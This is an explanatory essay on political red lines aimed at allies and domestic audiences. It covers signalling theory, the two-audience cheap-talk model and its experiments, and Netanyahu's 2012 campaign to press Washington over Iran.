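# Red lines addressed to allies and domestic audiences rather than adversaries

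## What is a red line, and who is meant to hear it?

In international politics, a red line is a limit that a government declares, warning that it will respond seriously, often with force, if another government crosses it. The adversary is the government whose conduct the line is meant to limit. In an early diplomatic use of the phrase, Israeli foreign minister Yigal Allon said in 1975 that Washington had drawn a red line which the Arab countries knew they must not cross. Robinson, Diehl and Pack point out in *Crossing the Red Line* that the practice is as old as threats. Much of the recent writing concerns nuclear weapons. A state that wants to keep a rival from getting the bomb has to choose where to draw its line, and Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, list uranium enrichment, a nuclear test and the construction of a weapon among the options.

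Robinson and colleagues define red lines by their purpose, which is to change what another country decides to do. That is the usual purpose, but public statements also reach allies, voters and reporters, and leaders sometimes draw a red line mainly for them. The intended audience of a red line is whoever the speaker most wants to influence.

For any threat, we need to find out separately whom the speaker made it for and whether the speaker would carry it out. A leader who makes a threat for voters to hear may still carry it out. Much of what follows depends on keeping these two questions apart.

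### Deterrence, resolve and credibility

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by threatening to retaliate so harshly that it isn't worth doing. A government that threatens to bomb any country that invades it is trying to deter invasion. Political scientists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which uses a threat to demand a change. Robinson and colleagues give the example of Turkey's 1998 demand that Syria expel the Kurdish militant group PKK. Compellent threats usually carry a deadline, and everyone can see whether the target has complied. Deterrent threats can stand for years, and it is hard to tell whether they worked, because an adversary who stays behind the line may never have planned to cross it.

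Resolve is the willingness to accept the consequences of carrying out a threat. Two countries with identical air forces can differ in resolve if only one would accept casualties and a long war. Credibility is the listener's belief that the speaker will act. Listeners can misjudge resolve, doubting a leader who fully intends to fight or believing one who is bluffing. Credibility also varies among listeners, so two governments, or two officials in the same government, can hear the same threat and disagree about whether the speaker will carry it out.

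During the American and Israeli argument over Iran's nuclear programme, Makovsky (2012) wrote in *The Case for Humility* that people were confusing red lines with public ultimatums, when what matters is "what Tehran views as credible -- however it is conveyed". A red line can deter an adversary only if the adversary believes it, whether it is delivered in a public speech or privately through an intermediary.

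Credibility here means a listener's belief in a threat. The word is also commonly used for a country's record of keeping its commitments, and the two meanings are sometimes confused. It often had this second meaning in the American debate over bombing Syria in 2013. Some commentators thought that record was worth a war, and others thought it was no reason at all to use force. The Monkey Cage's *“Credibility” is not everything but it’s not nothing either* (2013) rejected both positions. A good record may well help a listener believe the next threat.

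### Cheap talk and costly signals

A threat can be hard to believe because words are easy to produce. Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they require no sacrifice to make, nobody can check them and they do not bind the speaker.

Cheap talk can be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer doesn't know and considers the two equally likely. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

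A leader who would fight usually wants the adversary to believe the threat, and so does a leader who would back down. Farrell and Rabin observe that listeners still start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask something like "Why would she want me to think that?", rather than treating all talk as noise. With a public red line, it is also possible that the speaker cares little what the adversary thinks and is trying to influence someone else.

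A costly signal is a word or act that someone without resolve would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of sending one in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader can tie her hands, by arranging to suffer later if she makes a threat and does not follow through, or sink costs, by spending now on something such as a troop mobilisation and being unable to recover the money whatever happens next.

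An example with invented numbers shows the difference between tying hands and sinking costs. Suppose a leader would lose 10 by fighting and 6 by letting the adversary cross her line. Without a public threat, she would let it pass. If she makes the threat on television and voters would punish a retreat by a further 5, she would lose 11 by backing down, so she fights. She has tied her hands. If she instead spent 5 on an expensive gesture, that 5 would be gone whether or not she fought. She would lose 15 by fighting and 11 by backing down, so she would still back down. Sunk costs work by helping the adversary tell leaders apart, because a leader who expects to retreat has less reason to spend the money.

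That political price of 5 is an audience cost, the price a leader pays at home for making a threat and then backing down. In Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, two leaders in a crisis choose from moment to moment whether to attack, escalate or give way, and the audience cost rises as the public confrontation goes on. A retreat that costs little in the first week may ruin a leader in the sixth. (How heavily voters really punish retreat is a matter of dispute.)

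Real signals rarely belong to a single type. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building it is a sunk cost, but the United States must also keep paying for guards and upkeep and bear the risk of accidents. Quek calls this future burden an installment cost and treats it as a separate kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops, the textbook example of a sunk cost, also improves the army's chance of winning. If the 5 in the earlier invented example is spent on moving troops, and those troops cut the cost of fighting from 10 to 5, then the total is 10 for fighting and 11 for backing down. A leader who would have backed down after spending the 5 on a gesture with no military value would now fight.

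The models differ on whether leaders bluff. In Fearon's 1997 analysis, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. In Slantchev's, where mobilisation does both at once, some do. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffs in his model does not seem to operate in every real crisis. There is some evidence that practitioners read signals roughly in line with the theory. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both hand-tying and sunk costs affected how much resolve they saw in a leader.

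A public red line falls between cheap talk and a costly signal. Declaring it does the leader no immediate harm, but abandoning it may do serious political damage if people at home are paying attention. Because that risk can make the threat more credible, a leader who cares only about the adversary can have a good reason to speak in public. Publicity alone therefore does not show that the speaker had another audience in mind.

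### Three other audiences

Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that in many crises each leadership tries to influence several audiences at once: the adversary's leaders and public, its own allies and population, powerful bystanders, and international opinion. The more audiences leaders address, the more ambiguous their words become, and they can fail to convince any of them. Singh, in *Red Line Iran Would Take Seriously*, complained in October 2012 that President Obama was asking Israel for patience while warning Iran that time was limited, and that neither seemed to believe him.

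Small and middling powers have an important audience in a patron, a stronger ally on whose arms, money or protection they depend. Makovsky uses the word for Washington's relation to Israel. A client cannot order its patron to act, but it can threaten to start a war that the patron would hate to be dragged into. The patron may then tighten sanctions or issue its own threat to prevent that war. The client may also doubt the patron's promises. Makovsky recalls that on the eve of the 1967 war Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, went to the White House to remind President Johnson of an American commitment to intervene if Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Johnson's government was occupied with Vietnam, and Israel was on its own. An Israeli leader who remembers this might put little trust in a private promise and might well want the patron to commit itself in public. The best-known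 example of a client pressing in this way is Prime Minister Netanyahu's demand in 2012 that Washington announce a red line for war with Iran. *Puzzled By a 'Red Line' Demand* (The Washington Post, 2012) described his demands as almost daily.

Patrons also address red lines to the allies they protect. Perkovich notes that allies under American nuclear protection fear both that the United States will abandon them and that it will drag them into a war of its own making. A fierce statement eases the fear of abandonment but worsens the fear of being dragged into war.

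Voters are the next audience. *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, a formal model of crises and re-election, starts from the fact that statements which deter enemies abroad also raise a leader's standing at home. An observer therefore cannot easily tell which effect the leader wanted, though adversaries do guess. When Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles during a crisis in May 2002, India's foreign ministry dismissed them as "missile antics" for the benefit of the Pakistani public. That may have been right, but a government that dismisses a rival's threat in this way has its own audiences to think about. The remark was convenient for India because it let the government look calm while declining to escalate, and Perkovich reads it that way.

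Leaders can also draw a red line when they are asked a question they have no prepared answer to. "I haven't decided" sounds weak on camera, so they may use a firm phrase before there is any policy behind it, mostly to look decisive to the people in the room and those watching at home. Obama's 2012 remark to White House reporters about chemical weapons in Syria may be an example.

An older case is a speech in January 1950 in which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded five months later. The New Republic's *The Unintended Implications of Obama’s Syria Statements* treats the remark as off the cuff and suggests it may have encouraged the invasion. Acheson later insisted that only "acts and facts" could have done so, and the question is still disputed. The essay compares the remark with Obama's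 statement in August 2011 that the time had come for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to step aside. The White House expected the Syrian opposition to remove Assad and had no plan to use force, but several of Obama's senior officials seem to have thought the statement implied help for the rebels if they faltered.

### Two separate questions

A red line can be addressed to the adversary or to another audience, and the threat behind it can be earnest or for show, which gives four possibilities. An earnest threat is one the speaker intends to carry out if the adversary crosses the line. A threat for show is one the speaker makes for its effect on an audience, without intending to carry it out. When that audience is the adversary, a threat for show is commonly called a bluff.

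| | Earnest | For show |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly for the adversary** | President Putin's nuclear warning of 21 September 2022, which Perkovich judges serious | Soviet hints in 1969 of a nuclear strike on China |
| **Mainly for someone else** | An invented case: a client tells its patron in public that it will strike alone unless the patron acts, and means it | Pakistan's missile tests of May 2002, if India's description of them was right |

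Placing each case is a judgement, because outsiders can't observe intentions. The Soviet case is fairly well documented. In September 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet writer with KGB connections declared in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear installations were pointing at Chinese nuclear facilities, but ended by saying there were no noticeable preparations for war in Moscow. Michael Gerson, whose study Perkovich cites, found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously considered a strike. They wanted to push Beijing into negotiations, so the threat was meant for the adversary even though it was empty.

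People with access to secret intelligence saw Putin's warning differently. Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine, and American agencies privately told President Biden that the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons could be as high as 50 percent if its front lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea came into doubt.

People most often overlook the hypothetical case in the table, in which a leader uses a threat to press an ally and also means to carry it out if the pressure fails. Israel acted alone in 2007 when it destroyed a reactor in Syria. By Makovsky's account, American intelligence had confirmed that Syria was building the reactor for a military purpose but had not recommended an attack, and senior American officials had other priorities. Had an Israeli leader publicly warned Washington beforehand, an observer who dismissed the warning as a lobbying tactic would have identified its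 audience correctly but failed to foresee the attack.

Perkovich stresses that leaders may not know their own minds, particularly about what they will do once their first plan fails. Someone improvising at a press conference may have no settled intention. A threat can also move from one part of the table to another after the speaker has made it. The leader in the invented example had no wish to fight when she went on television. Because voters would penalize her 5 for retreating, fighting then became the less harmful option. The line she had drawn for show now bound her, though her view of the adversary had not changed. An earnest threat can likewise stop being earnest when the war goes better than the speaker feared or the stakes shrink. A threat is therefore earnest only as of a particular date, and the date that matters most to the adversary is the day it considers crossing the line.

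## How does a second audience change what a threat tells the adversary?

A leader who threatens an adversary on television can't give her voters a different message. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied this kind of problem, asking why people make some claims in public and others in private, and whether a politician should meet conservative and liberal constituents separately or together. They found that a second listener can make a speaker more or less honest, depending on what the speaker wants that listener to believe.

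### The model

The speaker is a leader who has drawn a red line and knows whether she will strike if the adversary crosses it. Neither of her two listeners knows. One is the adversary, and the other might be her voters or a patron. Each listener chooses between two actions, and the one it prefers depends on whether she will strike. For example, the adversary holds back if it expects a strike and crosses the line if it doesn't.

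Let v1 be the leader's gain when the adversary correctly believes she will strike, rather than wrongly believing she won't. Let v2 be her gain when the adversary correctly believes she won't strike, rather than wrongly believing she will. If v2 is negative, a leader who won't strike would rather the adversary believed she will. Let w1 and w2 be her corresponding gains from the other audience's beliefs.

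Suppose the leader talks to the adversary in private and the adversary believes her. If she will strike, she gets v1 by saying so and 0 by denying it. If she won't, she gets v2 by admitting it and 0 by bluffing. She therefore tells the truth in both situations only if v1 and v2 are both at least zero. If either is negative, she will sometimes lie, and an adversary that understands her position will disregard what she says.

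A public message reaches both audiences, so she has to add up the payoffs from their reactions. If she tells the truth, she gets v1 + w1 when she will strike and v2 + w2 when she won't. If she lies and both audiences believe her, she gets 0. Honest public talk is possible only if both sums are at least zero.

With threats, v2 is usually the troublesome number, because a leader who would back down wants to be believed too.

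### Discipline

Suppose a leader has v1 = 2 and v2 = -1. If she won't strike, she is better off by 1 when the adversary wrongly fears that she will. The adversary therefore learns nothing from a private threat, because she would make the same threat whatever she intended.

Suppose the leader's voters also hear the threat, with w1 = 1 and w2 = 3. The 3 reflects how voters would punish a leader who let them expect a strike and never delivered one. The public sums are now 3 and 2. A leader who won't strike does better by admitting it, because she avoids losing 3 with voters and loses only 1 with the adversary. Only a leader who will strike makes the threat, so an adversary that had put the chance of a strike at 30 percent should be certain of one after hearing it.

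Farrell and Gibbons call this discipline, because the voters' presence keeps the leader honest with the adversary. The voters' penalty could be as low as 1 instead of 3, because it only has to cancel the gain from bluffing. Whether real voters punish empty threats even that much is contested.

### Subversion

The opposite can happen when private talk would have worked. One example is v1 = 2 and v2 = 1. Perhaps the adversary would attack first if it feared a strike, so a leader who doesn't plan to strike wants the adversary to know that.

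If this leader also has an audience at home that rewards tough words whatever follows, with w1 = 1 and w2 = -2, the public sums are 3 and -1. She threatens if she will strike, and she also threatens if she won't, because admitting that in public would leave her worse off. The adversary hears the same speech either way, so its estimate stays at 30 percent. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. It hurts the leader who means what she says, since she can no longer distinguish herself from one who doesn't.

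An adversary in this position has learned nothing from the speech, so it has no new reason to think the threat is empty. It still faces a 30 percent chance of a strike, which may be enough to deter it. Suppose that holding back leaves the adversary better off by 4 if a strike was coming and worse off by 1 if none was. At 30 percent, its expected gain is 1.2 and its expected loss is 0.7, so it holds back.

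### The five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort every combination into five cases. The table gives an invented example of each. In each pair of numbers, the first is for a leader who will strike and the second is for one who won't.

| Case | Adversary (v1, v2) | Other audience (w1, w2) | Public sums | Where honest talk is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | With either audience in private, and in public |
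| One-sided discipline | 2, -1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | With one audience in private, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | 3, -1 | -1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only in public |
| Subversion | 2, 1 | 1, -2 | 3, -1 | With one audience in private, but not in public |
| No communication | 2, -1 | 1, -2 | 3, -3 | Nowhere |

If the leader could be honest with each audience alone, the leader could also be honest with both together, because two numbers that are at least zero can't add up to less than zero.

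The public threat is uninformative in both of the last two rows. They differ in whether the leader would be honest with the adversary in private, which subversion requires. Since v2 is usually negative for threats, a leader with a bellicose public will more often be in the bottom row, where her voters do not reduce her credibility because the adversary wouldn't have believed her in private either.

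Whether a second audience makes public statements more or less informative can depend on how much the speaker cares about that audience. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a firm that would always try to scare a rival out of its market but would be honest with investors in private. The rival can learn something from the firm's public statements if the firm cares more about the investors, but if it cares more about the rival, even the investors learn nothing.

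They also apply subversion to diplomacy, in a footnote on treaty negotiations and summits. If every negotiating statement were public, they write, the talks might lose their real content and leave "only vacuous posturing", because statesmen playing to the public would have less reason to be honest with one another. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a later paper, explains posturing differently. In its model of bargaining by representatives, the people being represented can't observe how skilled their negotiator is. When they can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look good, which makes delay or breakdown more likely.

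Speaking publicly can also make a politician's words more credible to a foreign adversary. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, President Truman's administration repeatedly sent a senior official, Robert Lovett, to make sure that the campaign of Thomas Dewey, Truman's Republican opponent, would endorse his handling of the crisis. *Politics at the Water's Edge* (Ramsay 2004) offers an explanation for why Moscow might have cared about the views of a candidate who controlled no troops. In its model, the opposition knows how well the incumbent would manage a war, and it cares about the national interest as well as winning office. Voters and the foreign rival hear the same endorsement or criticism, so the opposition can't tailor its words to either, which gives them some credibility with both. A government assessing a rival's threat may therefore learn something from how the rival's domestic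 opponents respond to it.

### When the speaker would rather stay vague

Even where honest public talk is possible, listeners could ignore it, and then the leader would have no reason to be honest. Farrell and Gibbons think this is unlikely in the simpler cases, because the leader could point out that she would gain from being believed only if she were telling the truth, and the listeners would have no good counterargument.

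A leader may prefer to stay vague when the two audiences, left without information, would make opposite guesses. In the mutual discipline row, suppose the other audience is a patron that would restrain the leader if it knew she was going to strike. Suppose also that when she says nothing, the adversary stays cautious and the patron assumes there will be no war. Silence then gets her 3 either way, from the adversary's caution if she will strike and from the patron's confidence in her if she won't. Honesty would get her only 2 in both cases, so she stays vague. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who keeps both of them in the firm by not revealing which will get it. They suggest that such a speaker may refuse to make public statements at all.

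### A laboratory test

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to one player, who then sent the message "heads" or "tails" and could lie. Listeners chose an action, and everyone earned points they could exchange for money. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which both listeners received the same message. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round, which made it hard to build a reputation.

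The experiment turned subversion into one-sided discipline by changing one payoff. In both games the speaker earned 15 points if the second listener chose wrongly. In the subversion game she earned 10 if the first listener chose correctly, so a lie that both listeners believed earned her more than the truth. In the discipline game she earned 25 for the first listener's correct choice, so the truth earned her more.

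The next table shows how often speakers told the truth. At 50 percent, a listener learns nothing from the message.

| Case | Speaking to each listener alone | Speaking to both | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97%, 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96%, 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43%, 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | 72%, 63% | 56% | 50% |

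Each of the five cases allows two comparisons, one with each listener alone. In all ten, speakers changed their behaviour, or left it unchanged, as the theory predicts. The mutual discipline result is the most striking, since the same students whose messages were close to guesswork with either listener alone were almost always honest with both. Subversion occurred but was weaker than predicted, as speakers in that game still told the truth four times out of five.

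Listeners did worse, although their behaviour fitted the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. In the one-sided discipline game, the second listener should have believed every message, but acted on it only 17 percent of the time, even though speakers were truthful 92 percent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners saw their own conflict with the speaker and overlooked the other audience that was keeping her honest. In the subversion game, the first listener was also too distrustful, acting on the message 22 percent of the time when it was true 80 percent of the time. If governments make the same mistakes, they will dismiss some public threats they should take seriously.

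Listeners made fewer mistakes with practice, especially in the games they found hardest, but a government facing a new crisis doesn't usually have 20 rounds in which to learn. In the journal version, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2014) add that some players were consistently truthful as speakers and trusting as listeners, whatever the payoffs.

A second experiment supports the theory less. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that public talk disciplines speakers, but much less than predicted. Players reasoned fewer steps ahead about one another when talk was public. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, at least among people playing for small sums, but its size seems uncertain.

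### What the model leaves out

Farrell and Gibbons allow only two possibilities, so in their main analysis a speaker reveals everything or nothing. They note that with three possibilities there is no sharp line between discipline and subversion. Real leaders have intermediate options, such as a limited raid. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the truth fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, which could stand for how hard a leader would hit back. Each listener's bias is the distance between what the listener would do if it knew the truth and what the speaker wants it to do. When the speaker cares equally about both listeners, she talks in public as if to a single listener with their average bias.

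In Goltsman and Pavlov's main example, a public message conveys no information once the average of the speaker's two biases reaches 0.25. Biases of 0.5 and -0.5 cancel out, so she can be completely honest in public even though she could tell neither listener anything in private. Biases of 0 and 0.5 average 0.25, so the public learns nothing. If the second bias is a little smaller, she can convey something crude, such as whether the truth is high or low. An adversary might similarly learn from a red line that the response would be serious, but not what it would be. Goltsman and Pavlov also find that a speaker who combines public and private messages can often convey more than she could with either alone. Governments commonly use both, and their archives are the place to look for evidence of how rivals weighed them.

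The original model also assumes that each listener's interests don't depend on what the other does. That fits voters and a foreign rival better than it fits a patron and a foreign rival, because the patron's sanctions change what the rival gains by crossing the line. The results can change substantially when listeners decide together. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) study a group that votes on a proposal, such as a corporate board, and find that public talk is never worse for the proposer than private talk. In private, she would send each member whatever message was most likely to win a vote, so the members would learn nothing from her messages, and speaking publicly could not make them learn less.

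The model also attaches no penalty to speaking, and the leader decides whether to fight before she speaks, so a public threat can't commit her to fighting. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for retreat and finds that a small one can be dangerous because it neither stops an irresolute leader from bluffing nor makes her fight. The adversary then has reason to test some threats, and it will sometimes test one from a leader who fights.

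The adversary in the model also has no voters of its own. In Kurizaki (2007), *Efficient Secrecy*, both leaders have voters, and a private threat can be as effective as a public one even though the adversary only half believes the private threat and fully believes the public one. A more informative threat is therefore not always more effective, because the adversary's leader can give way without being humiliated at home if the threat stays secret.

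### What does the other audience reward?

A government reading a rival's speech has to guess the payoffs that students in the Princeton experiment could see on a screen. The guess matters because changing w2 alone moves a leader from the discipline row of the table to the bottom row. Before asking whether a leader sounds determined, the government should ask what the leader's other audience would do if it knew she did not intend to strike. If a patron tightens sanctions on the adversary only while it fears that its client will start a war, the client has good reason to sound dangerous, so its threats carry little information. The same threats deserve more attention if the patron would abandon a client that raised false alarms.

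The adversary can still learn from a threat when it is unsure how the leader's voters would react to a bluff. In the earlier example of the leader who gains 1 by bluffing, suppose the adversary initially puts the chance of a strike at 30 percent. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her voters would punish a bluff, in which case she wouldn't make one, and a 40 percent chance that they would applaud it, in which case she would. Out of 100 such situations, the adversary should expect 30 threats from a leader who will strike and 28 from one who won't (40 percent of the remaining 70). After hearing the threat, it should therefore put the chance of a strike at about 52 percent. If it then learned that her voters would punish a bluff, it should raise that estimate to 100 percent, and if it learned that they would applaud one, it should return to 30 percent.

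## Were Netanyahu's 2012 red lines on Iran aimed at Washington?

### Why a patron pays

A client's threat to start a war can win concessions from its patron, because the patron might have to rescue the client or suffer retaliation for an attack it opposed. Suppose the patron sees a 20 percent chance that its client will strike alone, and a strike would do the patron 100 units of harm. Its expected loss is 20 units, so it should be willing to make concessions worth up to 20 to remove the risk. The threat can therefore work even if the patron thinks it is probably empty, as long as the patron can't rule out a strike.

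The same arithmetic limits what the client can get. Suppose the client wants the patron to impose harsh sanctions on the client's enemy and to promise publicly to go to war if the enemy crosses a certain line. If the sanctions mean a loss of 8 for the patron but lower the chance of a strike by the client from 20 to 5 percent, they reduce the patron's expected loss from a strike by 15, so it should impose them. The promise might remove the risk of a strike by the client altogether. But if it leaves the patron with a 30 percent chance of having to fight a war of its own, also at a loss of 100, the patron's expected loss would rise from 20 to 30, and it should refuse. The patron can also restrain the client by other means. If a stream of visiting officials means a loss of 1 and lowers the chance of a strike to 10 percent, removing the rest of the risk is worth only 10 more to the patron.

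The patron fears what political scientists call entrapment. Sobelman (2018), in *Restraining an Ally*, takes up Glenn Snyder's point that a government that reassures an ally too generously in order to deter an enemy may embolden the ally and end up in its war. Sobelman argues that scholars had overlooked how a client can deliberately exploit this fear. Clients seldom drag powerful states into wars, and Michael Beckley found entrapment rare in the history of American alliances. But a president worried about a strike next month can't take much comfort from that record.

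Vipin Narang, who studies the nuclear strategies of smaller powers, calls the nuclear version of this manoeuvre a "catalytic" posture. A state with a small, usually unacknowledged arsenal threatens to reveal it, mainly so that a patron will step in before the crisis turns nuclear. President F. W. de Klerk described such a plan in 1993, when he told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear devices. If the situation in southern Africa became grave enough, he said, the government would have confided this to a major power such as the United States, hoping to persuade it to intervene. Israel threatened a conventional air strike in 2012, but its threat also relied on the patron's fear that the crisis would escalate.

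### From the "zone of immunity" to the drawn bomb

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, said that within about nine months Iran's nuclear programme would enter a "zone of immunity". He meant that Iran would have buried and dispersed so much of it that an Israeli attack would do too little damage to justify the risks. The United States had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them, so it could wait longer to attack.

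For Israel, waiting meant relying on an American president to act later. In an excerpt in Tablet from his 2018 memoir, Barak recalls Obama comparing Iran to a school bully and the United States to a bigger, stronger friend who wouldn't arrive until the afternoon. Barak replied that Israel couldn't be sure the friend would turn up. He thought Obama was sincere, but that no leader could guarantee what he would decide in a year or two, and that Obama would have to weigh American interests as they stood at the time.

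Sobelman identifies two Israeli demands: crippling sanctions on Iran's central bank and oil exports, and a credible American threat of force. To get either, Netanyahu and Barak had to make Washington take the prospect of an Israeli strike seriously. When Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, visited in October 2011 and asked for early warning of any attack, they refused. Barak then alarmed the Americans in private while calming Israelis in public. Around the turn of the year he told Panetta that Israel wanted to postpone a large joint exercise due in the spring, and that it was discussing whether to strike. The Israeli public heard that the exercise was being postponed because of American budget constraints and a wish to avoid provoking Iran. Two days later Barak said on army radio that a decision to attack was "very far off".

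Both governments were already talking about red lines. In January 2012, Panetta told CBS that Iran would cross an American red line if it developed a nuclear weapon or closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. The Washington Institute reported that Netanyahu told the Knesset the next month that the whole world, not just Israel, had to identify red lines for Iran.

Obama went further in March. He told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that "as president of the United States, I don't bluff". Two days later he told the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, that his policy was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and that his options included military force. Both statements threatened Iran, but Sobelman thinks Obama directed them more at Israel. Panetta later described them as "carefully crafted" gestures meant to reassure the Israelis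 that Washington would not abandon them. The threat may still have been sincere, since Obama said years later that he would have attacked if he had seen Iran break out and build a bomb.

The gestures did not convince Barak, who privately wondered whether "I don't bluff" was itself a bluff. The day after the speech, Netanyahu told Obama at the White House that Israel must remain master of its fate where its survival was at stake, and he repeated the line to the same lobbying group that evening, according to the Jewish Journal.

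By September Netanyahu wanted a more exact commitment. RealClearWorld's *War and Bluff* (2012) reported that Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, had said there was no "redline" that would compel the United States to attack if Iran crossed it. On 11 September Netanyahu answered that leaders who refused to set such limits for Iran had no moral right to put a "red light" in front of Israel. David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, gathered that Netanyahu wanted an ultimatum, or a deadline for Iran to stop enriching uranium. The White House believed it had already drawn a clear enough line in March.

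Obama refused to set a red line during an hour-long telephone call. His advisers told PBS NewsHour's *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012) that a red line would commit the United States to war at a time of Iran's choosing and show Iran how far it could go without any risk. Panetta complained publicly that people use red lines "to try to put people in a corner". That fairly described Netanyahu's aim, which was to leave Obama less freedom to decide later.

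On 27 September Netanyahu drew the line himself at the UN General Assembly, using a red marker on a cartoon of a bomb to show the point beyond which he said Iran must not go in enriching uranium. At its current pace, he said, Iran would get there in the spring or summer of 2013. PBS NewsHour pointed out that this also set a line for Washington. Israel would wait until after the American election in November, but it would strike if Iran kept enriching uranium for another nine months and the United States did nothing. Newsweek presented the episode similarly in *Bibi and Barack Butt Heads Over Iran* (2022), an excerpt from Netanyahu's memoir, saying that Obama wanted to delay, so the prime minister drew his own red line.

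### Whose behaviour was he trying to change?

The evidence that Washington was the main audience is strong. In *Israel Caught Between the United States and Iran* (2012), Shlomo Ben-Ami, a former Israeli foreign minister, wrote that Netanyahu was campaigning to force Obama to set a red line, and that the hints of a unilateral attack were part of the campaign. American officials who dealt with Israel thought much the same. Dennis Ross, who handled Iran policy at the White House, recalls Ehud Barak arguing that Israel had to act sooner because its bombs were weaker, and says that he and his colleagues took this as an attempt to pressure them. His account appears in *The Secret History of the Push to Strike Iran* (2019), a New York Times magazine history for which Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti interviewed dozens of officials.

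Netanyahu similarly told them that the more the Americans realised an attack was drawing near, the more they stepped up the sanctions. He has an interest in claiming credit for the sanctions, but he would hardly describe the threat this way if he had been thinking only of Tehran.

Sobelman calls the United States the direct target of Netanyahu's campaign and Iran its ultimate target. This seems right, because Netanyahu had little leverage over Iran and hoped to use America's, which was much greater. Iran did keep its stock of enriched uranium below the limit he marked at the UN, by converting much of it into a powder unsuitable for further enrichment. But The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran* dates that policy to the summer before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused it, though the earlier threats might have.

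Israeli voters were also an audience for the red lines. The journalists Yossi Melman and Dan Raviv wrote in Newsday after the UN speech that Netanyahu would probably call an early election and that frightened voters would favour an apparently strong leader. Meir Dagan, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had suspected in 2010 that Netanyahu and Barak wanted a war for the support it would bring them. But when Netanyahu considered attacking in defiance of Washington in August 2012, the Israeli public as well as the military resisted.

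Netanyahu also had American politics in mind. He asked members of Congress to press Obama over Iran, and some American officials feared that he was threatening a strike partly to help Mitt Romney, Obama's opponent, win the November election. Barak writes that in the summer of 2012 a confidant of Netanyahu sounded him out about attacking two weeks before the vote, when Obama would feel compelled to support Israel, or at least not to criticise it. Barak calls this "a political trap for the president of the United States". If the story is true, the timing of an actual attack, not just the threat of one, would have depended on its effect in Washington.

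### Was it a bluff?

People who doubted Netanyahu usually said that he was bluffing. They thought he wanted sanctions and an American commitment and never intended to attack.

The bluntest testimony for this comes from Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff of Israel's armed forces until early 2011, who supposedly told his American counterpart that Netanyahu's and Barak's talk of a military option was "empty words". +972 Magazine's *IDF Chief of Staff told US Israel has no military option* translates a newspaper column in which Shimon Shiffer reported that Barak, who was feuding with Ashkenazi at the time, had accused him of saying this. Ashkenazi was leaving his post when the column appeared, so his remark, if he made it, concerned the situation in 2010. It is weak evidence of what Netanyahu meant to do two years later, after the military had improved its plans.

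Melman and Raviv had correctly argued before the UN speech that no attack would come that year, and afterwards they wrote that Netanyahu's new timetable tacitly confirmed the bluff. Allison and Feldman (2012), in *Why Netanyahu Backed Down*, agreed that moving the date had ended speculation about a strike before the American election. But the speech is weak evidence for a bluff, because a prime minister who wanted to attack but couldn't get his generals or ministers to agree would also have had to move the date.

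There is better evidence that some of the preparations were partly for show. The Israeli military analyst Ron Ben-Yishai reported in August 2012 that the government had called some of its alerts to make the Americans and Europeans put more pressure on Iran. Tamir Pardo, Dagan's successor at the Mossad, received an order in 2011 to be ready for an attack within 15 days, and thought it might be a signal to Washington. He also thought a prime minister had no right to give such an order merely as a drill, because its consequences were so serious.

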